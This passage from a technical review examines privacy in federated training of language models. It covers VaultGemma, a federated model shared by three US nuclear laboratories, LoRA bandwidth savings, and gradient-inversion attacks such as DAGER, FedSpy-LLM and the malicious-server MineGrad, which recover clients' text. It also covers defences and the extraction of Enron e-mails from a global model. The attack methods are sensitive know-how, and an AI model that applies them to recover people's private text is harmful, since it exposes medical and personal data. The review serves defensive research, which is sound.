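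The resulting model is about as good as GPT-2, an ordinary model of similar size from about five years earlier. On ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, GPT-2 51.1% and Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size, 71.3%. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the scores were 11.2%, 6.0% and 39.8% respectively. The gap to Gemma 3 on TriviaQA makes sense, because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

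In return, VaultGemma showed no memorisation when the team tested it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its continuations with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, exactly or approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. This is good evidence that VaultGemma resists one kind of extraction, but the test does not cover membership inference or more determined attacks. Protection against those depends on the formal guarantee.

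VaultGemma's guarantee of $\varepsilon\le 2$ at $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ looks stronger than Gboard's, but it protects only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A person who wrote a hundred blog posts therefore gets much weaker protection than $\varepsilon\le 2$. Google also did not use federated learning to train VaultGemma. It used the same centrally stored collection of web pages, code and scientific articles as for an earlier Gemma model. VaultGemma shows that private training can work for a model with a billion weights if data is plentiful and each sequence is protected separately. Reaching the same quality with a limit per person would be harder.

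For a keyboard, fine-tuning looks like the more promising route. Google could take a large model trained on public text and fine-tune it with LoRA on what people type, so that noise is added to perhaps a million weights instead of a billion. Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not protect the people whose data went into the original model, and that calling the result private can mislead. They are right about the model as a whole, but fine-tuning would still fully protect the typed text. It is unknown whether data from ten or twenty million phones would be enough, because McKenna and colleagues studied only training from scratch and left fine-tuning to later work.

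## A language model trained across three US national laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. Each laboratory holds technical documents that it cannot easily share with the other two. Commercial language models were not trained on these documents and often answer questions about the laboratories' work badly. The laboratories have therefore trained shared models by exchanging weights while each keeps its documents on its own computers. These models have at least a billion weights, compared with at most 10 million in Gboard, and their size creates problems that do not arise in federated training on phones.

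### From prototype to classified machines

According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), a pilot project led by Sandia produced a prototype within about a year. The team named it Chandler, after a city in Arizona, a symbolic midpoint between the three sites. Laboratory executives signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and permits the transfer of weights.

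Torchtitan, an open-source program from Meta, trains the model at each site, and NVIDIA FLARE (NVFlare), also open-source, coordinates the federation. An NVFlare client runs on each site's login node, the shared computer that staff use to access the supercomputer. The client submits a training job to the supercomputer's queue, collects the new weights and sends them over an encrypted connection to a server at Sandia for averaging.

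The programme for an NVIDIA event (2025) describes an earlier design called swarm learning, in which the clients communicate directly and a randomly chosen client does the averaging in each round. Carlson (2026) explains in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* that the team uses a central server for larger models because the clients' login nodes have too little memory for averaging.

Carlson also describes a test on public data. The team continued pre-training Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024. Each laboratory received a third of the papers. The sites made two passes over the data in eight rounds, so each worked through a quarter of its share before each averaging step.

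| Model | All papers, one site | Sandia's third alone | Federated, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

The federated runs took 4 and 13 hours longer than training on Sandia's third alone, partly because the jobs had to wait in the supercomputers' queues. The times would have been about the same if the sites were equally fast and exchanging weights took no time. The 70-billion-weight model trained faster than the 8-billion one only because the team gave it 64 processors instead of 4.

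In *From Pilots to Production*, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) call the workflow, previously a prototype, "production-ready". They report that the laboratories have deployed it on classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own proprietary data.

The laboratories' public accounts give little indication of how good the models are. Carlson says the arXiv test was meant to compare the quality of federated and ordinary training, but the accounts contain only training times and processing speeds. Sandia Lab News mentions that researchers tested the final model's output but does not give the results. The accounts also leave out Chandler's size, the text of the memorandum, the amount of internal text from Los Alamos and Livermore, and any test of whether the models leak their training data. Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, but not the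 missing scores for models trained on public papers.

### What crosses the network in each round

In each round, a client training a model with 7 billion weights uploads 14 gigabytes and downloads another 14 to receive the global model. The total is 28 gigabytes per client, or 84 gigabytes for a federation of three.

The saving from LoRA depends on how many of the model's matrices receive the small added ones. Suppose the model has 32 layers and LoRA applies to two matrices in each layer, both with 4,096 rows and columns. At rank 8, every such matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers, so a client sends

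$$32\times 2\times 65{,}536\approx 4.2\text{ million numbers},$$

or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. This is about 1,700 times less than the full weights. Applying LoRA to every large matrix in the model would reduce the advantage to a few hundred times.

Senders can also store each number less precisely. NVIDIA's *Efficient Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs* describes an NVFlare feature that converts weights to 16, 8 or 4 bits for transmission and restores the original format before averaging, although this does not recover the lost precision.

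| What the clients exchange (7 billion weights) | One upload | Three clients, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 16 bits each | 14 GB | 84 GB |
| Full weights, 8 bits each | 7 GB | 42 GB |
| Full weights, 4 bits each | 3.5 GB | 21 GB |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer, 16 bits each | 8.4 MB | 50 MB |

Yao and colleagues describe a method called FedKSeed that cuts uploads much further, to a few thousand bytes, while still adjusting all the weights. The client and server generate the same random directions from a shared list of seeds. The client measures how its error changes when it moves the weights a little in each direction, and sends only those measurements. The server can then use them to reconstruct the change to the weights.

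Bandwidth is probably a smaller problem for the three laboratories than these figures suggest. Sending the 8-billion-weight model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two minutes, while a round of the arXiv test lasted 3.5 hours on average. Volunteers with home internet connections would benefit far more from LoRA. The laboratories' choice of full weights also makes sense for continued pre-training, which aims to teach the model a lot of new material and may need larger changes than LoRA's thin matrices can represent.

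Memory was a bigger problem at first. Averaging requires several copies of the model, and the login nodes have limited memory, which is shared with other users. Carlson, Kotevska and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 gigabytes per copy in 32-bit precision, but that figure fits 16-bit precision, and a 32-bit copy would take 280 gigabytes. The developers of NVFlare solved much of the problem by reading and sending the weights in pieces, so a machine no longer has to hold every copy in memory at once. Carlson reports that memory is no longer a bottleneck.

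### Uneven data and unequal machines

An even split of arXiv papers is an easy case because the three parts are similar. The laboratories' internal documents are unevenly distributed, and Sandia's first set contains about 150 million tokens. Weighting each laboratory by its amount of data, as is usual, would let the largest collection dominate the model, while equal weights would give a small and perhaps narrow collection as much influence as a large one.

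When sites have different specialities, their copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train between rounds. Kotevska and colleagues report a separate experiment that tests this more directly. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on four Department of Energy supercomputers, each with different types of chemistry task, such as reactions on one and the properties of molecules on another. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 25% to 69%.

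The shared model also did better than any model trained at a single site. This shows that averaging can combine different specialities, but a model trained only on reactions is a weak baseline for a test that covers all the tasks. Kotevska and colleagues do not compare the shared model with one trained on the pooled data, which would show how much federation reduces quality.

Differences in hardware mostly slow training. Livermore uses AMD processors and the other two laboratories use NVIDIA's, and the team chose Torchtitan partly because it runs on both. With the 70-billion-weight model, Carlson measured 638 tokens per second per processor on AMD machines and 391 on NVIDIA machines. The team divided the model differently on the two systems, so the figures do not show which chip is better, only how large the gap between sites can be. If two sites with these speeds had equal amounts of work,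 the faster one would be idle for 39% of every round.

Queues make the waiting less predictable. The chemistry experiment avoided them by reserving 64 nodes at each of the four facilities for the same period, with more than 1,700 graphics processors in total. In a smaller trial without reservations, queue delays varied widely and could take up most of the total time. The researchers then designed FedQueue, an averaging method that accounts for expected delays. In simulations with delays recorded at real facilities, it reached a target accuracy 60% faster than four existing methods. The three-laboratory project still requires every site to finish each round. Carlson names this requirement as a main cause of failures at large scale, as do Kotevska and colleagues.

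### Averaging LoRA updates correctly

Full weights can be averaged directly, but averaging LoRA's two matrices separately introduces the error described earlier. If one client finishes with $B=1$ and $A=1$ and another with $B=3$ and $A=3$, the mean of their weight changes is 5, but the product of the averaged matrices is 4.

For any number of clients $K$, with $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ as the averages, the error is

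$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}B_kA_k-\bar B\bar A=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(B_k-\bar B)(A_k-\bar A).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12\big[(-1)(-1)+(1)(1)\big]=1$, which is the missing amount. The formula gives zero error if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and the error tends to grow as their matrices become more different. It is therefore likely to be largest for organisations with different specialities, which have the most to gain from combining their data.

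FFA-LoRA keeps $A$ fixed and shared, which removes the error and halves the upload when the two matrices are the same size. This makes the weight change less flexible, because it can depend only on the combinations of inputs that $A$ computes. At rank 8, these are eight combinations of a layer's 4,096 inputs, fixed before training begins.

FlexLoRA, another method in the survey by Yao and colleagues, lets clients train both matrices. The server multiplies each pair, averages the products and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix with two thin ones, to produce a new pair. The average is correct, but the approximation can lose part of it. For example, the average of three weight changes of rank 8 can have a rank of up to 24, which the server must reduce to 8.

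Stacking the matrices instead of averaging them avoids both errors. For two clients,

$$\tfrac12\begin{bmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix}=\tfrac12\left(B_1A_1+B_2A_2\right),$$

which gives 5 in the example. The stacked matrices grow with the number of clients, so each download becomes larger. Clients also have to merge the result into the frozen weights before starting the next round, or the matrices keep growing.

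The choice also affects privacy. Secure aggregation gives the server only a sum, which is all that FFA-LoRA needs, whereas FlexLoRA's server needs each client's matrices separately to multiply them. Noise for differential privacy is also easier to handle when only $B$ changes, because multiplying two noisy matrices also multiplies their noise. For a federation that wants these protections, FFA-LoRA may be the better choice even if the model learns somewhat less.

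### Federated pre-training and its software

The three laboratories started from models that Meta had already trained on ordinary text. Federated pre-training from scratch is more ambitious. In 2024, Sani and colleagues presented *Photon* as the first complete system for doing this and trained models with up to 7 billion weights. They report better predictions than with centralised training and 64 to 512 times less communication than ordinary distributed training. Most of the saving comes from letting each site take many training steps before it sends anything, whereas ordinary distributed training combines gradients after every step.

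Flower Labs (2025), the company behind Photon, describes more than a year of training runs as "public demonstrations". These runs show that distant computers can train a model together over slow connections. Whether organisations with private text would pre-train a model this way depends more on contracts and trust than on bandwidth.

Some recent work uses the same method without any private data. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) reports a short pre-training run of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 512 graphics processors in a single Italian supercomputer. Groups of processors averaged their weights every eight steps. The aim was speed, and federation did not protect the data because it was all in one place. In *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call federated pre-training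 "largely unexplored" for models that handle images as well as text. Their method keeps the language model and the image model frozen and trains only the part that connects them.

The laboratories evaluated three general frameworks, NVFlare, APPFL and Flower, all of which initially had trouble handling models as large as language models. NVFlare became the project's main tool. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* documents its support for training all of a model's weights, for LoRA, and for learned prompts, which leave the model itself unchanged. APPFL, from Argonne National Laboratory, ran the chemistry experiment on four supercomputers. Flower comes from the company behind Photon. Carlson found that communication in APPFL and Flower was still somewhat slow. Yao and colleagues list packages built for fine-tuning language models, such as OpenFedLLM and FederatedScope-LLM, which researchers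 can use to compare methods on standard datasets.

The software is mature, but that is little evidence of how widely organisations use it for language models. Gboard's small models are in everyday use. According to a talk summary from NVIDIA, five pharmaceutical companies took less than ten weeks to fine-tune OpenFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, on their own confidential data. Photon and the chemistry experiment remain demonstrations. The three-laboratory project is between demonstration and everyday use. The laboratories have trained models on real restricted data, but they have not reported whether their staff use the models in daily work.

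### Custody of the files and secrecy of their contents

In federated training, each laboratory keeps its own files. A Los Alamos document stays on Los Alamos machines under Los Alamos rules, so someone who breaks into Sandia's storage will not find it there. The laboratories do not have to copy their archives into a common database, which would be an attractive target. This can make a joint model possible for organisations that are not allowed to hand over their files.

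Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) refers to "federated large language models that keep NNSA data secure". The published evidence does not support so broad a claim, because a model's weights are computed from its training documents and can reveal some of their text. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say it has to be managed through surrounding controls and reviews before release. They also write that nobody has yet validated a way to measure such leakage in realistic federations of this size.

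The public accounts do not report that the laboratories added noise for differential privacy or used secure aggregation. Even with secure aggregation, each of the three laboratories could work out the combined contribution of the other two. All three also need the finished model, so people who were never allowed to open the original file could extract anything the model has memorised from it. The laboratories probably have less reason to fear a malicious participant than an open federation does, since they belong to the same agency and know one another, but this does not reduce the risk of accidental disclosure.

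Differential privacy would be hard to reconcile with the project's purpose. Carlson writes that the laboratories' data is hard to share "but the knowledge is useful", so the model is meant to share knowledge between laboratories. As with VaultGemma, a strong privacy limit would tend to suppress facts that appear in only one or two documents, which may be the facts staff at other laboratories most want to know. Limiting the influence of a whole laboratory would be stricter still, because there are only three contributors.

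The laboratories therefore have to decide which knowledge the model may transfer between them, and then check that it transfers nothing else. They could begin with the arXiv models, where they can test without risking secrets whether the shared model completes passages that appeared in only one site's papers. In its 2025 announcement, Sandia Lab News left the problem to future research, which is supposed to ensure that the model understands the shared data without memorising or replicating it.

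## Recovering clients' text from the updates they send

The server at Sandia receives weights from the other two laboratories, and Google's older keyboard system received updates from phones. Researchers who study gradient inversion, the reconstruction of text from these weights or updates, consider two kinds of server operator. An honest-but-curious operator runs the training as agreed but examines everything that arrives. A malicious operator also tampers with what the server sends out, for example by altering the model so that the clients' updates reveal more.

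### Why a gradient contains its inputs

A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and passes these vectors through many layers. Most of its weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix. During training, the program also computes an error vector for each token, which shows how the loss would change if the layer's output for that token changed. With input vectors $x_i$ and error vectors $e_i$, both written as columns, the gradient of the layer's weights is

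$$G=\sum_i x_i\,e_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose a model uses vectors of only two numbers and a client trains it on the single word "fever", whose vector is (2, 1). If the error vector is (0.5, −1), then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The server receives only the matrix on the right. Both of its columns are multiples of (2, 1), so the input must lie on the line through the origin and that point. The server also has the embedding table, because it distributes the model. If "cough" is (1, 2) and "rash" is (−1, 1), then "fever" is the only one of the three words whose embedding is on that line.

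With more tokens, each column of $G$ is a mixture of all the input vectors. Two tokens define a plane, and $t$ tokens define a space of at most $t$ dimensions. BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 use vectors of 768 numbers, so a short text occupies only a small part of the available space. An attacker can test every word $v$ in the vocabulary by measuring how much of its vector lies outside the exposed part:

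$$r_v=\frac{\lVert x_v-QQ^{\top}x_v\rVert}{\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the columns of $G$. Words from the client's text score 0 if the error vectors differ enough from one another. If the text has 100 tokens, a random vector scores about 0.93, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. The test fails once the number of tokens reaches the number of entries in each vector, because the exposed space then includes every vector.

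Images are harder to recover than text because they have no vocabulary. Any of the infinitely many points in a plane could be part of a picture, whereas only a few could be words. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search with an image generator trained on similar pictures. Even so, different starting guesses could lead to different pictures with nearly the same gradient, some with patches in the wrong places.

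### Attacks that leave the training unchanged

In the first attacks on text, the attacker started with a random input, computed its gradient and adjusted the input until this gradient resembled the client's. LAMP, from 2022, also used a language model to favour natural sentences.

DAGER (2024) instead uses the test described above. It finds the tokens and positions whose vectors fit the first layer's gradient, then assembles them into sentences with a similar test on the second layer. This suits models such as GPT-2, in which a token's internal vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time. In BERT, each internal vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test whole sentences, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with sentence length.

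In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) reran the LAMP and DAGER attacks on BERT-base. They measured how much of the original text each attack recovered using ROUGE-1, which compares single words, and ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words. On single sentences from CoLA, a collection of short English sentences, LAMP scored 84% on ROUGE-1 and 46% on ROUGE-2, while DAGER scored over 99% on both. With four sentences in the batch, LAMP fell to 40% and 6%, and DAGER to 90% and 85%.

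The FedSpy-LLM attack combines the two approaches. It adjusts a guess so that its gradient matches the client's, and penalises guesses whose vectors fall outside the exposed space. It then orders the recovered tokens by trying each remaining token in the next position and keeping the one whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. On BERT-base with batches of four CoLA sentences, this ordering step raised the score for word pairs from 13% to 90%.

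The attacker is an honest-but-curious operator who sees each client's update separately. The clients freeze the embeddings, as is common in fine-tuning, which removes one easy source of leakage. The limit was 32 tokens for CoLA texts and 256 for clinical notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database. The table gives the scores for single words when the client trains all the weights except the embeddings.

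| Model and text | 1 text per batch | 8 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, clinical notes | 86.6% | 50.9% | 29.8% | 10.2% |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 94.5% | 79.8% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, CoLA | 98.5% | 94.2% | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights, CoLA | 100% | 98.2% | 87.2% | 69.1% |

The larger Llama model leaks more, which is consistent with its longer vectors. They have 8,192 numbers against 4,096 in the smaller model, so more tokens fit before the exposed space fills up. FedSpy-LLM also recovers less of longer texts. With a single film review on BERT-base, it recovered nearly all tokens in texts of up to 40 tokens and more than 70% in texts of up to 55. The attack needs modest computing power. The clinical-note experiments with batches of four took 14 hours on two graphics processors, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

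FedSpy-LLM's advantage over DAGER is less clear than Meerza and colleagues suggest. On GPT-2 with CoLA, DAGER recovered more words at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, and FedSpy-LLM only overtook it at 128, with 33% against 24%. Meerza and colleagues also give two scores for FedSpy-LLM on the smallest GPT-2 with batches of 64, 47.7% in one table and 86.3% in another. The higher score is identical to DAGER's in the first table, so it may be a copying error. The advantage is more convincing for BERT and T5, where DAGER's search grows too large.

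### Whether LoRA hides the text

LoRA updates contain fewer numbers than full updates but don't necessarily reveal less, because a text can be encoded in very few numbers. Choosing 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 250 bits, which would fit into 16 16-bit numbers. A single rank-4 LoRA matrix in BERT-base has 3,072 numbers.

LoRA makes the geometric test harder. The gradient of the small matrix that receives the layer's input has only as many columns as the rank, so at rank 8 it exposes a space of at most eight dimensions, however long the text. DAGER therefore needs a rank at least as large as the number of tokens. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note that ranks typically lie between 1 and 64, and they found that DAGER's recovery of 16-token texts dropped sharply at ranks below 16.

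Meerza and colleagues tested FedSpy-LLM with SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, at rank 32. They also tested FedAdapter, which inserts small trainable layers into a frozen model. To deal with the smaller gradients, they added a penalty on the parts of a guess that the gradient contains no information about. The table shows word and word-pair scores on CoLA with four sentences per batch.

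| Model | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.6% / 90.1% | 72.5% / 42.1% | 49.6% / 31.2% |
| GPT-2 | 94.3% / 91.2% | 61.9% / 40.3% | 45.7% / 33.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 96.6% / 93.1% | 55.7% / 36.3% | 41.1% / 30.0% |

LoRA partly protects clients' text from an operator who only reads the updates they send. It reduces the number of words the operator recovers by a fifth to two-fifths, and the number of word pairs by more than half. An attacker can still learn a good deal from half the words of a medical note, and this protection is a side effect of the rank, which engineers choose for other reasons. Badiya and colleagues similarly conclude that LoRA weakens the signal for images but doesn't prevent leakage.

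### A server that alters the model

MineGrad, the attack by Sami and colleagues, assumes a malicious operator who can manipulate both the pre-trained model that clients download and the LoRA matrices they receive in each round.

The altered model carries the token vectors through its layers almost unchanged instead of processing language, and strong artificial position codes mark where each token stands. The operator sets the LoRA matrices so that the token at one chosen position dominates each column of the gradient. A matrix of rank 4 then reveals four tokens, and the next layer can reveal four more, so the rank no longer limits the attack to short texts. In a twelve-layer model where eleven layers each have LoRA matrices at one place, rank 4 is enough for 44 positions.

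Sami and colleagues simulated 100 clients fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa models to classify news, reviews and questions. At rank 4 with 16-token texts, the attack recovered the text perfectly or almost perfectly on three of the four models, and 93 to 95% of the tokens on BERT-large. On GPT-2, it recovered over 99%. With 32-token texts, recovery on RoBERTa-base fell to about 80%, but the operator can raise it by also altering the embeddings.

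The attack recovered 98% to almost 100% of the tokens in batches of eight texts, and 42% to 52% in batches of 64. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. When a batch contains several texts, the attack finds which tokens occur at each position but not which text each token belongs to, so the attacker would still have to sort them into sentences.

MineGrad's weakness is that it ruins the model. Sami and colleagues argue that users would not notice, since federated training often runs in the background at night and the attack needs only one round. That is plausible for phones, but a hospital that tries the model on a few examples before training would see that it does not work. Sami and colleagues leave attacks that preserve the model's performance to future work.

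Badiya and colleagues show that tampering can be less visible. In their attack on image models, the server adds trainable position vectors to every layer and announces them as part of the design. They class this operator as honest-but-curious, because the clients know the architecture and the model performs at least as well as before. But the server can also use the added vectors to learn where each part of the picture belongs. On CIFAR-10, the vectors cut the squared error of the reconstructions to roughly a tenth, an improvement of about 10 decibels on a standard measure. A client could detect this kind of attack only by understanding why the operator chose the architecture.

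### Defences and their costs

**Larger batches and more local steps.** Larger batches need more memory but no change to the model. The results above show that leakage falls as batches grow, though slowly for large models. At 64 sentences per batch, FedSpy-LLM still recovered 69% of the words from the largest Llama. MineGrad recovered about half of the tokens at the same batch size.

Most of these attacks assume that a client sends the gradient of one batch instead of the result of many local steps. If the embeddings stay frozen and the client uses plain gradient descent, the first layer's inputs do not change between steps, so the sum of many gradients is still a mixture of the same input vectors. Extra steps therefore protect the client mainly by adding more text to the mixture. Optimisers such as Adam disturb this pattern because they rescale each entry of the gradient separately, but Sami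 and colleagues found that Adam made almost no difference to MineGrad when the client took a single step.

**Secure aggregation** lets the server learn only the sum of many clients' updates, so an honest-but-curious operator would have to recover text from the equivalent of one very large batch. Meerza and colleagues exclude secure aggregation from their threat model, so their results are not evidence against it. The original protocol scales poorly to large federations because doubling the number of clients quadruples the traffic, but later versions are much more efficient.

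A malicious operator can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. The target receives the manipulated LoRA matrices and everyone else receives zeros, so their programs return zero gradients. The sum then equals the target's gradient, much as in the attack that used fake phones against Google's older system. Sami and colleagues recovered all tokens of 16-token texts this way, and 80% of the tokens of 32-token texts, whether the federation had 25 clients or 100. Clients could prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive, which adds very little overhead. That would not help if the operator sent the same harmful model to everyone and filled the federation with fake clients.

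**Clipping and noise.** The attack papers provide little evidence about how much noise clients must add to their updates to stop gradient inversion. Meerza and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 0.3 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, which reduced FedSpy-LLM's word score for film reviews on BERT-base from 76.9% to 59.1%. They did not add more noise because accuracy dropped substantially, but they do not report by how much.

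They call this setting differential privacy, but it gives no meaningful guarantee. With the formula used for Gboard, one such step has a privacy budget of about

$$\rho=\frac{0.3^2}{2\times 0.00001^2}=450\text{ million},$$

compared with 0.215 for a whole training run of the new keyboard model. The experiment shows that a tiny amount of noise does not stop the attack, which nobody should find surprising. A budget that would stop it can be costly, as the near-random results on film reviews at $\varepsilon$ below 3 suggest.

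Noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 made little difference to MineGrad, but the altered model also makes the gradients unusually large. Clipping them to 1 stopped the attack, and differential privacy always includes clipping. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack was not redesigned for clipped gradients. If clipping only shortens an update, its direction still contains the text. The attacker can then compare directions instead of lengths, as Sami and colleagues do for Adam, and any further protection has to come from the noise.

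Some simpler defences were less effective. Setting the smallest 99% of the gradient's numbers to zero had no effect on MineGrad, because the altered model concentrates the text in the few large numbers that remain. Dropout, which randomly disables connections in the attention layers during training, reduced recovery to 92–95% of tokens at a rate of 0.1 and to about 60% at 0.4.

**Freezing and masking layers.** *AEGIS* (August 2026) presents a defence that blocks three sources of leakage at once. The first is the gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. DAGER normally uses these gradients, so the client freezes the layers. The second is the gradient of the embedding table, which can reveal words even more directly because, in the simplest case, only the rows for words in the text differ from zero. The client keeps 30% of the real gradient in those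 rows and adds noise to every row. The third is the gradient of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and expose the same kind of space as the attention layers. The client masks this gradient with noise too.

*AEGIS* reports that this defence reduced word recovery from at least 87% to at most 0.5% in tests on eleven models with up to 13 billion weights, and that the models predicted held-out text at least as well as models trained without it. These results come from one training run per combination of model and dataset, and the settings raise doubts about how much the models still learn. For vectors of 768 numbers, the noise in an embedding row is about 92 times as long as what remains of the real gradient. The strongest setting, used against attackers who know the defence, removes all of the real gradient from the feed-forward matrices. The good predictions may therefore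 come more from the original pre-training than from the clients' data.

Freezing the attention layers also conflicts with the common practice of placing LoRA's trainable matrices there. A federation that adopted this defence would have to put them in other layers.

The privacy claim also depends on the attacker. *AEGIS* proves that frozen layers send no gradient and that noise removes the difference between zero and non-zero rows, but its evidence for protecting the feed-forward layers is experimental. It simulates an informed attacker by redirecting DAGER, the 2024 attack, to the masked feed-forward gradients. It also describes FedSpy-LLM as reading words from the embedding gradient, but Meerza and colleagues freeze the embeddings and read the attention gradients, so a test based on that description would not test the published attack. *AEGIS* does not cover malicious servers such as MineGrad's,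 and its single-step setting leaves out an attacker who collects updates over many rounds and can partly average out the fresh noise added in each.

### Laboratory settings and real federations

The experiments resemble some federations much more than others. In the three-laboratory test on scientific papers, each site processed about 167 million tokens before it sent its weights. The geometric test cannot work at that scale, because even the largest Llama 3.1 model in the experiments has vectors of only 8,192 numbers. An honest-but-curious server at Sandia could hardly reconstruct whole documents this way, although the trained model may still have memorised parts of them.

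A phone with a few dozen short messages is much closer to the laboratory setting, and so is a clinic that sends an update after every small batch of notes. LoRA makes such frequent updates practical, so a federation that adopts it to save traffic may end up computing each update from less text, which leaves that text more exposed. Engineers can keep the savings and avoid this risk by running many local steps before each update.

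Average scores are also a poor measure of harm. A low average over thousands of notes can include a serious leak from one of them, and ROUGE-1 counts a recovered "the" as much as a recovered diagnosis. Meerza and colleagues therefore also measured the recovery of names and clinical terms in sample texts. In a note about a newborn, FedSpy-LLM recovered the surname except for its last letter, the sex and the admission to intensive care, although it repeated a word and garbled the end of the sentence. Its score for such details was 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for DAGER.

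None of these experiments measured how much text an attacker can recover after thousands of local steps. Badiya and colleagues tested updates from several steps, but with images and small batches. Until someone tests thousands of steps on text, a federation can at least compare the number of tokens behind each update with the length of the model's vectors and the rank of its LoRA matrices. This comparison helps only if the clients have also checked the model they were sent.

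## Extracting training text from the finished federated model

Gradient inversion requires access to a client's update, which secure aggregation can hide. The global model is harder to hide, because every client receives it in every round and outsiders may later use it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, found that this averaged model can reproduce clients' e-mails. They were testing the view, held by some researchers, that sharing the model is harmless because averaging should keep the general knowledge that clients have in common and lose the details of individual texts.

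Averaging the clients' models does dilute what each one learns from its own text. If only one of four clients holds a telephone number, its copy of the model becomes more likely to produce that number, and averaging keeps roughly a quarter of the change. Much less would remain if the clients were thousands of phones, but a federation of a few organisations dilutes each text very little.

### Four clients and the Enron e-mails

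The attacker in this study is one of the clients. It follows the rules and sees the global model after each round, but never another client's update. Secure aggregation would not stop the attack, which needs only the combined result.

The main experiments use the Enron collection, about half a million e-mails from some 150 employees of the American energy company. Four clients fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 13 billion weights for 60 rounds. In each round, every client took 200 training steps with eight texts per step, for a total of 384,000 texts across all clients and rounds. The clients used each text only once to prevent overfitting. Guo and colleagues also tested Reddit comments, US federal court documents and two other models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

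The researchers set the attacker two tasks. In the first, the model received only a start-of-text marker and generated 30 texts at random, and the researchers matched each one with the most similar text in the training data. In the second, the model received the first 80% of a real training text and had to complete it. For this task, the researchers drew 100 texts per round from those the clients had just used.

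ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Call Anna on Friday at noon" and "Call Ben on Friday at noon" share five of their six words, so they score 0.83 even though the name is wrong. A score above 0.95 means the completion matches the training text almost word for word.

### How much text the models reproduced

| Llama model | Near-verbatim completions, rounds 1–10 | Near-verbatim completions, rounds 51–60 | Mean ROUGE-L, all rounds |
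|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.130 |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.162 |
| 8 billion | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.181 |
| 13 billion | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.191 |

Each percentage is out of 1,000 completions, so the 8-billion-parameter model produced 4 near-verbatim completions in the first ten rounds and 15 in the last ten. Larger models reproduced more, although the step from 8 to 13 billion parameters is small and also switches generation, from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 2.

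Even a poor completion can contain a correct telephone number. Guo and colleagues therefore took the best-reconstructed 30% of samples and counted by hand how many telephone numbers, e-mail addresses, names, dates and web links the model had recovered. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered 14 of 84 (17%) at round 3 and 44 of 118 (37%) at round 60. The 1-billion-parameter model recovered 32 of 101 (32%) at round 60. These proportions cover only the attacker's best results, so the rate over all the texts is probably much lower.

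In the task without any input, the best scores approached 100%. The researchers report the mean of the top 10%, which is only three of the 30 texts, and each of those could be matched with any of hundreds of thousands of texts in the training data. Exact matches are a more concrete measure. Four of the 30 texts from the final 8-billion-parameter model contained sensitive details that exactly matched a training text, as did 10 of the 100 completions.

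### Why two successive models reveal more than one

The global model reflects training from all the rounds so far, while the difference between two successive models reflects only the latest round. In this experiment, using the difference narrows the source from as many as 384,000 texts to 6,400.

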